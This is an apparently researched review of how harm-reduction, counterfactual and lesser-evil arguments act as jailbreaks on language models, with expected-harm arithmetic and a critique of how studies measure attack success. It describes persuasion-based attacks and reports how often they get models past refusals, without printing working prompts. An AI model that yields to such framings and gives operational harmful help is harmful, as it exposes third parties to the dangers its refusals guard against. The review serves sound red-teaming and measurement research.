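# How well harm-reduction and lesser-evil arguments work as jailbreaks of AI models

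## Three arguments that helping does less harm than refusing

In AI safety, harm-reduction and lesser-evil arguments are attempts to persuade an AI model not to refuse a request by appealing to consequences. The user usually concedes that the request is risky but argues that helping would leave the world no worse off, or even better off. Nurses, outreach workers and worried parents make these arguments in good faith. People trying to get something dangerous from a model also make them, often in nearly the same words, and the model may have nothing else to judge by.

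### Refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to continue all sorts of text, including harmful text. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant, which includes teaching it to refuse some requests. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Chua, Thai and colleagues, 2025) says this training usually combines two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference-based optimization, developers compare alternative replies to the same prompt and adjust the model to make the better one more likely. Both methods mostly rest on the assumption that a request is either safe, so the model should comply, or unsafe, so it should refuse.

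The boundary that results can be brittle. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, put two prompts to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. Both asked for the same technical information about pyrotechnics. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered in full; the other sounded slightly more suspicious, and o3 refused outright. This is a single pair, chosen to illustrate a point, so it shows that such a thing can happen and not how often. Yuan and colleagues blame the training, which had taught the model to judge the intent behind a prompt more than the danger of the answer. (For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completion training, which scores the answer.)

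A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are strings of characters found by computer search that look like gibberish to people. Others are ordinary prose and depend on framing, meaning the reasons, claims or context that someone puts around a request without changing its core. A bare request is the harmful request without any framing.

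### Why developers do not want a refusal every time

Harm reduction was a public-health practice long before people used it as an argument to jailbreak chatbots. In the 1980s, as HIV spread among people who injected drugs, health services in several European cities began to hand out sterile needles. They reasoned that many clients would keep injecting regardless of advice, and that a clean needle would at least keep the injection from passing on the virus. Supervised consumption rooms, drug-checking services and the overdose antidote naloxone have the same rationale. Practitioners accept that they will not prevent all drug use, and try to make it less dangerous.

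A model that refused every question about illegal drugs would fail people who want to know which two substances are deadly together, or what an overdose looks like. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, commits to giving people who use products such as ChatGPT easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information". For information with both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI draws the line by level of detail. For example, a model may describe methamphetamine in general terms and stress its dangers, but it may not give a recipe with quantities, temperatures or durations. The rule forbids operational content, which is material that someone could act on directly, such as instructions or code, as opposed to explanation or judgement. It has no exception for a good cause. A model may therefore respond to a harm-reduction argument with warnings and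 general facts, but it should not provide the recipe.

OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the guidance had been reorganized around five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. Someone who argues that helping does less harm than refusing is, in effect, using the second part of that definition to argue against the first. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that the gravest prohibitions had not changed and the ranking of instructions had not fundamentally changed, so the 2025 wording is still a fair guide to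 the policy, though not to every sentence of it.

### The three appeals

Suppose the harmful act has probability q and severity s if the model refuses, and probability q' and severity s' if it helps. Severity is on a scale where twice the number means twice as bad. The expected harm is then q × s for refusing and q' × s' for helping.

A **harm-reduction appeal** is the claim that a risky act will happen anyway and that help would make it safer. In symbols, q is near 1, and q' × s' is smaller than q × s. If q is near 1, help can hardly make the act more likely, so whether the claim holds depends almost entirely on whether s' is below s.

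A **counterfactual appeal** is the claim that the model's help changes nothing (q' = q and s' = s), because the act or the information is available without it. A familiar example is that anyone could find the answer with a search engine. This is a weaker claim than the first, since the person says only that helping does no added harm, not that it benefits anyone. It is also easy to get wrong, because a model that collects public facts from twenty web pages, explains them and corrects the reader's mistakes may still raise q. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's policy on illicit requests now uses much the same test, which is whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action".

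OpenAI accepts counterfactual reasoning for text that the user has pasted in. A model may translate or summarize most such text, even text it should not write itself, because the user already has it and the added risk is minimal. The exception does not cover a link or a title, and the model may not fill in missing parts. OpenAI rejects the same reasoning for private information about people, which the model should decline to provide even if it is somewhere online. The difference seems reasonable, because a user who pastes text already has it, whereas a home address can be online and still be hard to find, and finding it may be the entire harm.

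Another of OpenAI's examples shows that expected harm is not the only ground for refusing. OpenAI wants the model to answer a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of a given radius, but to refuse if the user wants the volume in order to buy enough explosive. The counterfactual appeal is about as strong as it can be in the second case, since the formula is in geometry textbooks, but OpenAI still wants a refusal because helping would implicitly endorse the plan. This concern about complicity applies whatever the values of q and s.

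A **lesser-evil appeal** is the claim that refusing would lead to something worse than helping. It adds a separate harm, with probability r and severity t, that follows only if the model refuses. The expected harm of refusing is now q × s + r × t, while the expected harm of helping is still q' × s'. If r × t is large enough, this calculation favors helping even if the person concedes that help makes the original act more likely and no safer. Chua and colleagues study dilemmas of this kind, where every available response has some bad consequence and refusal is framed as the catastrophic choice.

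OpenAI addresses this appeal more directly than the other two. It says that a claim that thousands will die unless the model complies should not change how the model interprets its higher-level rules, and that the model should generally decline to argue about how those rules apply. If two rules of the highest rank conflict, the model should default to inaction. A lesser-evil appeal can create such a conflict by setting the rule to try to prevent imminent real-world harm against the ban on dangerous instructions. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, gives a more general reason, which is that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously.

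Such a policy gives the wrong answer in a real emergency where only the forbidden help would work. Developers also can't avoid the problem by training models to stay away from moral trade-offs altogether. Chua and colleagues note that philosophy students and clinicians facing high-stakes decisions need a model that can reason about them.

### What the model cannot check

Whether helping reduces expected harm depends heavily on q. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the act is very likely without help, with q = 0.9 and s = 10, and that help makes it certain but safer, with q' = 1 and s' = 6. Expected harm falls from 9 to 6, so helping is the better choice by this measure even though it makes the act more likely.

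Now suppose the person exaggerated. They did not know how to go about it and would probably have given up, so q was 0.3, and help raises it to q' = 0.8. The act is still safer with help (s' = 6), but expected harm rises from 3 to 4.8. With those values of q' and s', helping lowers expected harm only if q was above 0.48.

The severity figure can fail as well. A person may take the instructions and ignore the precautions that came with them.

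| Case | q | s | Expected harm if the model refuses | q' | s' | Expected harm if it helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act very likely, help makes it safer | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Act unlikely until help makes it feasible | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 0.8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Act very likely, precautions ignored | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A model usually cannot tell from a message which row the sender belongs in. All three people can write the same thing, and the person in the second row has every reason to copy the person in the first. The model is therefore choosing a policy for everyone who sends that message. Helping someone in the first row prevents 3 units of expected harm, and helping someone in the second adds 1.8. If all the senders come from these two rows, a policy of helping reduces expected harm only when more than 37.5% of them belong in the first. The first-row share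 falls as people from the second row learn that an argument works and start to use it, so a policy that lowered harm when the developer adopted it can end up raising harm.

Lesser-evil appeals are worse in this respect, because a person can claim a disaster of any size. In the second row, helping is worse than refusing by 1.8 units. If the person adds that refusal may cause a catastrophe of severity 1,000, which help would avert, then a probability of 0.0018, less than one in five hundred, is enough to make helping no worse than refusing. A model that aims for fairness may have difficulty rating any story as less likely than that. Philosophers call this pattern Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough stake outweighs any reasonable doubt that it is real.

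### Neighbouring tactics, and changed requests

One taxonomy of persuasive prompts lists forty techniques, and people also press models without arguing about consequences. An appeal to authority is a claim about who is asking or who has approved the request. Flattery is praise for the model. In role-play, the user asks the model to answer as a character, often one who does not share its rules. Authority is the least clear-cut case, because a real toxicologist is less likely than a stranger to poison anyone, so a true claim of authority would bear on q. But the user leaves the model to draw that inference.

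Real messages mix harm-reduction arguments with claims about who the user is. For example, a user might say they are an outreach worker whose clients will inject drugs anyway. If the model then helps, we can't tell from that one exchange whether the argument or the job title caused it to comply.

Changing how a request is framed is also different from changing what it asks for. The two prompts that Yuan and colleagues gave o3 differed only in framing, because a full answer to one was a full answer to the other. An example from OpenAI is less clear-cut. OpenAI says a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for, without detailed instructions for carrying them out. A thief could learn something from the second answer, and OpenAI concedes that this is not ideal. Still, the shop owner and the would-be shoplifter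 have asked for different things.

A harm-reduction appeal can easily change the request as well as argue for it, because the argument itself suggests something safer to ask for. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a drug, and the user replies that people will make it regardless and that the model could keep them safe. If the model then lists the symptoms of poisoning and gives the number of an emergency line, it has answered a new, legitimate request while still refusing the original one. If it explains how to make the drug, the argument has worked as a jailbreak. An experimenter who scores both replies as successes will overstate how well the argument works as a jailbreak.

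## How researchers measure whether a framing works

To avoid that mistake, an experimenter has to score each reply against the original request, even if the argument invited the model to answer a milder one. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) measured the effect of a milder request by taking 265 requests for usable material, such as code or instructions, that a model sometimes refused, and rewriting each as a request to explain the same topic. The model answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries. Jordan left plainly harmful requests out of this test, so the result may not apply to them.

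### Compliance rate, lift and attack success rate

The simplest measure is the compliance rate, the share of replies that give what the user asked for:

compliance rate = complying replies ÷ all replies

Lift is the difference that a framing makes, in percentage points:

lift = compliance rate with the framing − compliance rate without it

If the target model (the model being tested) complies with 10% of requests on their own and 35% of the same requests with an argument added, the lift is 25 percentage points.

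Papers on jailbreaks more often report an attack success rate, which counts requests instead of replies. A request counts as a success if at least one of the allowed attempts at it succeeds. The definition that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give amounts to

attack success rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₜ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ)

where n is the number of requests, yᵢₜ is the reply to attempt t at request qᵢ, and J is 1 if the judge counts that reply as a success and 0 if not. Because the formula takes the maximum over attempts, one success in a hundred tries is worth as much as a hundred.

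*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates per prompt and per request for 200 harmful requests, averaged over ten models. Each request had only one bare prompt, so both rates were 18.4%. With persuasive rewordings, 69.9% of the prompts succeeded, and 76.2% of the requests had at least one prompt that did. The per-prompt rate therefore rose by 51.5 percentage points. The per-request rate rose by 57.8 points, but part of that increase came from the extra attempts.

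### Compared with what?

Lift over a bare request shows whether adding the framing helps the user, but not why. A harm-reduction argument also makes a message longer, gives it a concerned tone and supplies context, any of which might raise compliance on its own. Isolating the argument's effect requires a matched control, a prompt similar to the persuasive one in length, tone and context but without the persuasive element. Researchers at the Wharton School used control prompts in their experiments on authority and commitment. Suppose a model complies with 10% of bare requests, 30% of control prompts and 30% of prompts with the argument. The framing raises compliance by 20 points over the bare request, but its lift over the control is zero, so the argument itself contributes nothing.

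The two lifts can have opposite signs. Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. The 60 smaller requests were mild, each asking for a critical opinion about a class of institutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 29.8% of the time when Jordan asked directly and 13.8% of the time after it had refused the larger version, a lift of −16.0 points. In a control where the model first answered a harmless warm-up question on the same topic, it complied 0.3% of the time, so the lift against this control is +13.5 points. The signs differ in this way on four of the nine models Jordan tested.

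Both figures are correct. The lift is negative against the direct request because Haiku is more likely to answer when asked directly. It is positive against the matched control because a refused larger request reduces the chance of an answer less than small talk does. Jordan reports effects against the direct request, which seems the right choice for judging risk, since an attacker can always skip the earlier exchange. The matched control is more informative for explaining why an argument works.

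### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attack success rate rises with the number of attempts even if the attempts get no better. If each prompt succeeds independently with chance p, then all n prompts fail with chance (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, allowed up to 400 prompts per request, making as many as ten passes through forty persuasion techniques. They started a new conversation for each technique and stopped at the first success. Their success rate on GPT-4 was 92%. With n = 400, the formula gives that rate when p = 1 − 0.08^(1/400), or about 0.63%, so the reported rate can exceed 90% even when each prompt fails more than 99% of the time.

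Treating the attempts as independent is a simplification. Some requests are harder than others, which lowers the share of requests on which at least one prompt succeeds. If no prompt worked on half the requests and each prompt had a 1.26% chance of working on the other half, the average success rate would still be 0.63%, but 400 prompts would succeed on about 50% of requests instead of 92%. Some prompts are also better than others, which raises that share. If one of the 400 prompts always worked and the rest never did, the average success rate would be only 0.25%, but every request would succeed.

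The results on GPT-4 do not fit a constant chance either. At p = 0.63%, three passes (120 prompts) should have succeeded on 53% of requests, but Zeng and colleagues had reached 88% by then. Most requests succeeded early and a few kept failing. Their typical prompt therefore probably had a much better chance of success than the minimum, and the 0.63% figure shows only how little the 92% establishes by itself. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) deal with the problem by trying each prompt 40 times on each model, which gives an estimate of p for every prompt-model pair.

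Unequal numbers of attempts have also distorted comparisons between jailbreaks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 replies per request to choose from, while the other had one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success.

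A framing that is tried many times should be compared with a bare request tried just as many times. Language models generate words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, 100 times each. In a single try, every reply had contained a refusal phrase. With 100 tries, the attack success rate was 100% counting any reply without such a phrase, and 50% counting only those that a judge model also rated specific and convincing. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on the same model with 50 tries per unchanged request, at a setting that makes replies unusually random. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact, but it suggests that the jailbreak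 added little to the effect of repeated tries.

An attacker with a script can make 400 attempts, so the attack success rate is a reasonable measure of danger. But it is a poor measure of how well the framing persuades the model unless researchers also try the request without the framing the same number of times.

### When a reply counts as a success

Early studies often used a program that searched each reply for stock phrases of apology or refusal and counted any reply without one as a successful jailbreak. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of how this fails. A user asks for an advertisement that persuades children to eat laundry detergent, and the model writes a warning to parents instead. The program records a jailbreak because the warning contains no refusal phrase.

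Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, made the wider problem well known. They found that existing scoring methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked compared with human judgement. Part of the reason was that jailbreaks which got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable. The model no longer refused, but its answer was vague, wrong or beside the point. Their remedy, also called StrongREJECT, has a judge model rate each reply for specificity (s) and convincingness (c), both from 1 to 5, and decide whether it is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). The score is

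(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

which runs from 0 to 1. A refusal always scores 0. A reply with middling ratings of 3 and 3 scores 0.5, which falls just short for researchers who require more than 0.5.

Nguyen and colleagues scored eight kinds of jailbreak with three methods. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded 96% of the time by counting non-refusals and 2.7% of the time by StrongREJECT's criteria. In many cases the model had merely translated the request back into English. Persuasive rewordings held up much better, falling only from 62% to 52.7%, perhaps because the model was still reading ordinary English. But the third method, a classifier trained on human preferences between replies, gave them just 6.7%. The results by model, with the best of five rewordings for each request, were:

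| Scoring method | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting non-refusals | 26% | 92% | 68% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 18% | 2% |
| Judge model with StrongREJECT's criteria | 22% | 100% | 36% |

On Vicuna, the judge model counted more successes than the search for refusal phrases did, although its criteria look stricter. It must have classified some replies that contained a refusal phrase as successful. We can't tell from the table which method is right, because that would require human labels for the same replies.

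Other researchers use a single scale of harmfulness. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 score replies from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. Earlier work had found that this judge agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.792, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect. Compliance scales instead measure how much of the request the model fulfilled, usually with separate levels for full compliance, partial compliance and refusal. Jordan added a fourth label for replies that ask for clarification, and counted a success only if two judge models from different companies both chose full compliance. In a check of 100 replies, a human rater agreed with 91% of the verdicts on which the two judges agreed.

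The cut-off for counting a reply as harmful matters a great deal for harm-reduction appeals, because they invite partial answers full of warnings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) also uses five levels but counts level 3 and above as harmful. A level 3 reply gives some relevant information with significant caveats. Such a reply would probably count as a failed jailbreak under the rule that Zeng and colleagues used.

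### How often the judges are wrong

Different judge models can give very different results even with the same instructions. Davis and colleagues ran persuasive rewordings against a small Qwen model and asked three other models whether each reply complied. The attack success rate was 0% with one judge, 2% with another and 64% with the third. With StrongREJECT's instructions, the rates still ranged from 6% to 52%. All three judges were small models, and Davis and colleagues reran the attack for each one, so some of the spread may come from the reruns.

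In their own method, a model sees only the reply and reconstructs the request it would answer, leaving out any claimed motive. It then checks whether this reconstruction matches the original request better than several decoys do. With this method, the three judges gave success rates of 34%, 18% and 34%. The method rarely counts a refusal as a success, but it misses many real successes, so these rates are probably too low.

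Schwinn and colleagues compared four judge models with 6,642 human labels and found them little better than chance at classifying doubtful cases. The sample consisted mainly of such cases because, to save labour, people labelled only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. Attacks that make many attempts produce many doubtful replies, and even a low error rate can then inflate the results. If a judge wrongly counts 0.63% of refusals as successes, and its errors are independent, then 400 attempts per request yield a 92% attack success rate even if the model refuses every time. When Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms on one model, the attack with the most resampling went from the highest success rate to the lowest.

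Errors can create a lift as well as inflate a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on them.

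The same thing can happen between a bare request and a framed one. Suppose a model refuses both, but adds safety advice when it refuses the harm-reduction appeal. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of the curt refusals and 14% of the longer ones as compliance, the framing will appear to raise compliance by 13 points when it has no effect. An error rate of 14% is realistic. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people checked 500 of a judge model's verdicts and found that it had marked 43 of 314 safe replies as unsafe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related material, such as the reasons the request was dangerous. The judge marked unsafe replies as safe only three times.

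Judges can also miss harm in persuasive or rhetorical replies. *Say It Differently* (2025), a study of how tone affects refusals, reports that GPT-4.1 tended to do this, although it recognised plainly harmful instructions. A judge's accuracy may also depend on which model wrote the reply. In the human checks for *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts matched people's especially poorly on replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3.

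Human raters are the standard for these measurements, but they do not fully agree with one another. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, nine people rated the same 40 replies. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether it legitimised the harm and 0.63 on whether it enabled it. The distinction between legitimising and enabling harm is important for lesser-evil appeals because a model can accept the argument without providing anything usable.

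### The choice of requests

Most experiments draw on a few public sets of harmful requests:

- AdvBench dates from 2023 and contains many near-duplicates, so researchers often use a subset of 50. Zeng, Nguyen and Davis and their colleagues all tested persuasive rewordings on AdvBench requests.
- HarmBench has 400 requests, 200 of them of a standard type, which Zhang and colleagues reworded persuasively.
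- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, known as JBB-Behaviors, and a matching set of harmless ones.
- SORRY-Bench sorts unsafe requests into dozens of narrow categories and comes with reworded versions, some of which use persuasion techniques.

The requests in the first three sets come without persuasion, which researchers add themselves.

An attack's success rate on one set of requests may not hold on another. Chua and colleagues tested a persuasive attack designed by Zeng and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, and it succeeded on 3% of the requests in JailbreakBench and 20% of those in StrongREJECT. Another attack, which disguises the request as a puzzle, succeeded on 42% of JailbreakBench's requests and 23% of StrongREJECT's, so easier requests in StrongREJECT would not explain both results. The judge may also have differed, because Chua and colleagues used the one that each benchmark recommends.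 Their comparisons give no success rate for the bare requests, so the 3% and 20% don't show how much the persuasive framing raised the success rate.

Some requests labeled harmful are actually benign. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues resampled include one for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Models answer many such requests without any persuasion, which leaves a framing little room to raise compliance. If a model already complies 90% of the time, a framing can add at most 10 percentage points. Requests that a model refuses under any framing are equally uninformative. Wang and colleagues argue that the most useful prompts are those on which a model succeeds about half the time, and that these differ from model to model.

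A request set also limits which arguments an experimenter can test. A harm-reduction appeal makes sense for a question about drugs, where a person may be hurt by doing something badly. It makes little sense for an AdvBench request to write a letter with false accusations to someone's employer. An average over the whole set can therefore understate the appeal's effect on the requests it suits.

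## Where these arguments fall in taxonomies of persuasive prompts

Many researchers who test persuasion on models have chosen their arguments from a list of forty techniques that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024. No technique on the list is called harm reduction, lesser evil or anything similar. Prompts based on the list can still contain these arguments under other names, so anyone looking for evidence about them has to know those names.

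### Forty techniques from research on people

Zeng and colleagues took their techniques from twenty works of social science, mainly in psychology, communication research and marketing. The oldest is a 1964 article on logic and emotion in persuasion. Others deal with compliance, political advertising, rumours and messages that tell shoppers a product is scarce. Each technique has a name, a definition and an example of using it to persuade someone to quit smoking. Logical appeal, for instance, means using logic or reasoning to influence people, "not necessarily with lots of information", and its example lists the health effects of smoking.

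The techniques fall into broader strategies, such as an information-based one with logical appeal and evidence-based persuasion, a credibility-based one with endorsements by experts and authorities, and a commitment-based one, which includes the door-in-the-face technique that Jordan tested. The paper reports 13 strategies, but its table has 15 rows.

Zeng and colleagues class 31 techniques as ethical and nine as unethical. The unethical ones are threats, three kinds of deception and five kinds of what they call social sabotage, such as spreading rumours. They class a technique as unethical if it has bad effects on the person who receives the message. That criterion makes sense for persuading someone to quit smoking, but the victims of a jailbreak are usually third parties. A logical appeal therefore counts as ethical even when it gets a model to explain how to build a weapon.

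### The nearest matches

The taxonomy sorts messages by how they influence the recipient, whereas the three appeals differ in what they claim about the consequences of helping, so one appeal can use several techniques. A user who says that a risky act will happen anyway might support the claim with reasoning (logical appeal), statistics (evidence-based persuasion), a quote from a nurse (expert endorsement) or a friend's story (storytelling).

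Logical appeal is the best match for all three, because each is an argument, but the label covers arguments for any conclusion. In most of the examples that Zeng and colleagues print, the user argues that understanding a danger helps people guard against it, or that the knowledge is useful to science. This is a weak lesser-evil appeal, because if the model refuses, people stay ignorant and somebody may be worse off, so r × t is a little above zero. In a harm-reduction appeal, the user would instead argue that the act will happen whatever the model does. In one of the examples, the user even concedes that the information is hard to find, which is the opposite of a counterfactual appeal.

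The negative emotional appeal category seems to suit lesser-evil appeals because both dwell on suffering, but in its printed example the user never says that a refusal would cause the suffering described. The user describes the deaths and injuries that homemade bombs cause and then asks how the devices work.

On the list, "framing" means something narrower than any context around a request. It appears alongside anchoring and priming as a way to exploit biases in how people take in information. A standard example from psychology is describing the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. A lesser-evil appeal similarly presents refusal as a harmful act rather than the safe default, but it also adds a factual claim that refusal would cause a disaster.

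Shared values is a relationship-based technique in which the user tells the model that they both care about the same thing. A harm-reduction appeal might well begin this way, with the user saying that they both want to keep people safe. But a prompt with this label may invoke a common value without making any argument about consequences.

Misrepresentation is one of the three kinds of deception, and in the printed example the user falsely claims to be a forensic scientist. An invented story about clients who will inject drugs anyway would also count as misrepresentation, or as the neighbouring technique of false information. A nurse who sends the same message truthfully is making a logical appeal. Two identical messages can therefore be classed differently, one as ethical and the other as unethical, so neither a model nor an annotator can choose the label from the text alone.

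Threats resemble lesser-evil appeals in that the user says refusing will lead to harm. The person making a threat would cause that harm, usually to the listener, whereas in a lesser-evil appeal it generally has another source and affects third parties. A prompt can be both, as when a user promises to do something worse if the model refuses. Still, these differences make a poor result for threats weak evidence about lesser-evil appeals in general.

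Logical appeal is the only good match for the counterfactual appeal. Zeng and colleagues make the counterfactual argument themselves in their discussion of limitations. They point out that people could learn about drug smuggling from an internet search, so it is an open question how much real harm a jailbroken answer does.

### How the techniques ranked on GPT-3.5

To compare the 40 techniques, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 write three harmful requests for each of 14 risk categories in OpenAI's usage policy. They trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to reword requests using a named technique, and produced 20 rewordings of each of the 42 requests with each technique. This gave them 33,600 prompts, or 840 per technique. They tested the prompts on the ordinary GPT-3.5 of June 2023 and counted only replies with the top harmfulness score as successes.

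GPT-3.5 refused the bare requests, so each technique's success rate was also its gain over a bare request. But the experiment had no matched control, so something other than the technique may have caused part of that gain.

Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some risk categories, while threats did comparatively badly. In *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, Ke, Lai and colleagues (2025) name misrepresentation and evidence-based persuasion as the other top techniques. Two of the nearest matches for the three appeals were therefore near the top, and one did poorly.

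The ranking also changed with the subject. Logical appeal was highly effective for requests that amounted to practising law without authorization and less so for political campaigning, while negative emotional appeal worked better for campaigning than for law. Each comparison uses 60 prompts per technique and category, all derived from three requests, so one unusual request could shift a result considerably.

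The requests were poorly suited to harm-reduction arguments. The three in the illegal-activity category concerned smuggling drugs, stealing patents and selling organs, and none was a question from someone about to take a drug. Logical appeal therefore probably succeeded in that category because of other arguments.

More recent figures exist for two of the nearest matches, logical appeal and misrepresentation. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) rewords its unsafe requests using five of the forty techniques. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of psychologically informed refusals, reports how often a model complied with the reworded requests before additional training. The model complied with 59.3% of requests that used logical appeal, 49.4% of those that used misrepresentation and 45.2% of those that used evidence-based persuasion. Without rewording, the rate was between 16% and 22%, so logical appeal raised compliance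 by about 40 percentage points and misrepresentation by about 30.

### Ten passes through the list

In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues imitated a user who keeps trying. They trained a new rewording model on 230 prompts that had worked in the first experiment, then used it on 50 requests from AdvBench, making up to ten passes through the forty techniques. They succeeded on 92% of the requests with Llama 2 7B, 94% with GPT-3.5 and 92% with GPT-4. However, even weak prompts can reach rates like these when each request gets up to 400 attempts.

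The method was compared with other jailbreaks after three passes. These included PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps revising the request in response to the target's replies, and GCG, which adds a string of characters found by computer search.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion, three passes | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
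| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Anthropic's Claude models gave no top-scoring replies in three passes over 50 requests, which came to 6,000 prompts per model. Zeng and colleagues say only that success on Claude over ten passes was limited. In a separate test, however, handwritten templates that set up a fictional scene or role succeeded against Claude 2 in 376 of 3,850 attempts, or about 10%, and against Claude 1 in only 16.

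The paper also suggests that stronger models may be more vulnerable, since GPT-4 complied with more requests than GPT-3.5 in the early passes. The evidence for a general trend is thin, because the gap was only one request out of 50 after three passes and had reversed after ten.

The experiment also doesn't show which arguments worked. Testing stopped at the first success, so later techniques in a pass were tried only on requests that had resisted the earlier ones. The success rates are best read as historical results. All five models date from 2023, and Zeng and colleagues, who informed Meta and OpenAI before publishing, warned that their prompts might already have stopped working.

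### How the method fared in later tests

Later researchers have usually tested a reduced version of the method, and their results vary enormously.

| Study | Techniques | Prompts per request | What counted as success | Llama 2 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng and colleagues | 40 | Up to 400, any success | Top harmfulness score | 92% | 92% |
| Ke and colleagues | 5 | One per round, fourth round | No refusal phrase | 68% | 90% |
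| Nguyen and colleagues | 5 | Five, any success | StrongREJECT score above 0.5 | 22% | Not tested |
| *HarmBench* (2024) | 5 | Five, averaged | Trained classifier | 0.7% | 10.8% |

The last row comes from the paper that introduced the HarmBench requests and covers its 200 standard ones. Its rates must be averages over prompts rather than requests, because Claude 2's score of 0.1% would be only a fifth of one request.

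Averaging explains part of the gap between the first and last rows, but it can't explain why persuasive prompts did worse than bare requests in *HarmBench*. Across all the models tested, persuasive prompts succeeded 13.9% of the time and bare requests 23.9%, a lift of −10 points. Zephyr, an open model whose developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers, complied with 83% of the bare requests and 31.1% of the persuasive prompts. On GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B, the lift was positive but less than one point.

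The most likely explanation for the low success rates is that the rewording changed the requests. Zeng and colleagues had withheld their trained rewording model, so the *HarmBench* test used an ordinary model following written instructions. Zeng and colleagues had found GPT-4 unreliable when they tried this themselves. In one case it turned a question about self-injury into a request for healthy ways to cope, and such failures led them to train their own model. Under the *HarmBench* criteria, a reply that only discusses the harmful act does not count as a successful attack, so a helpful answer to a softened request counts as a failed one. The low rates therefore reflect the quality of the rewording as much as the models' resistance to persuasion.

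Persuasive rewording did better in other tests. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Persuasive rewording was among the most effective, though most of the 37 scored well below the results in the papers that introduced them. Nguyen and colleagues found that persuasive rewording had the highest average success rate of their eight methods by StrongREJECT's criteria, at 52.7% against 8% for bare requests. By the trained classifier, the figures were 6.7% and 1.3%. Both comparisons favour persuasion somewhat, because each request had five persuasive versions and only one bare version.

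The high rates that Ke and colleagues report are harder to trust. They revised their prompts over four rounds, using the success rate as feedback, and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They also noticed the prompts drifting away from the original requests, and their scoring method would count an answer to a drifted prompt as a jailbreak. For comparison, they copied the original method's success rates, 68% on Llama 2 and 88% on GPT-4, from the 2024 paper, which used a much stricter scoring rule.

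Some researchers have narrowed the test further. Chua and colleagues used logical appeal alone, because it had ranked highest and most resembled their own attack. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of building a model's character into its earliest training, uses a fixed set of 50 reworded requests. Tests that go by the original method's name now range from one prompt per request to 400.

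### Later taxonomies

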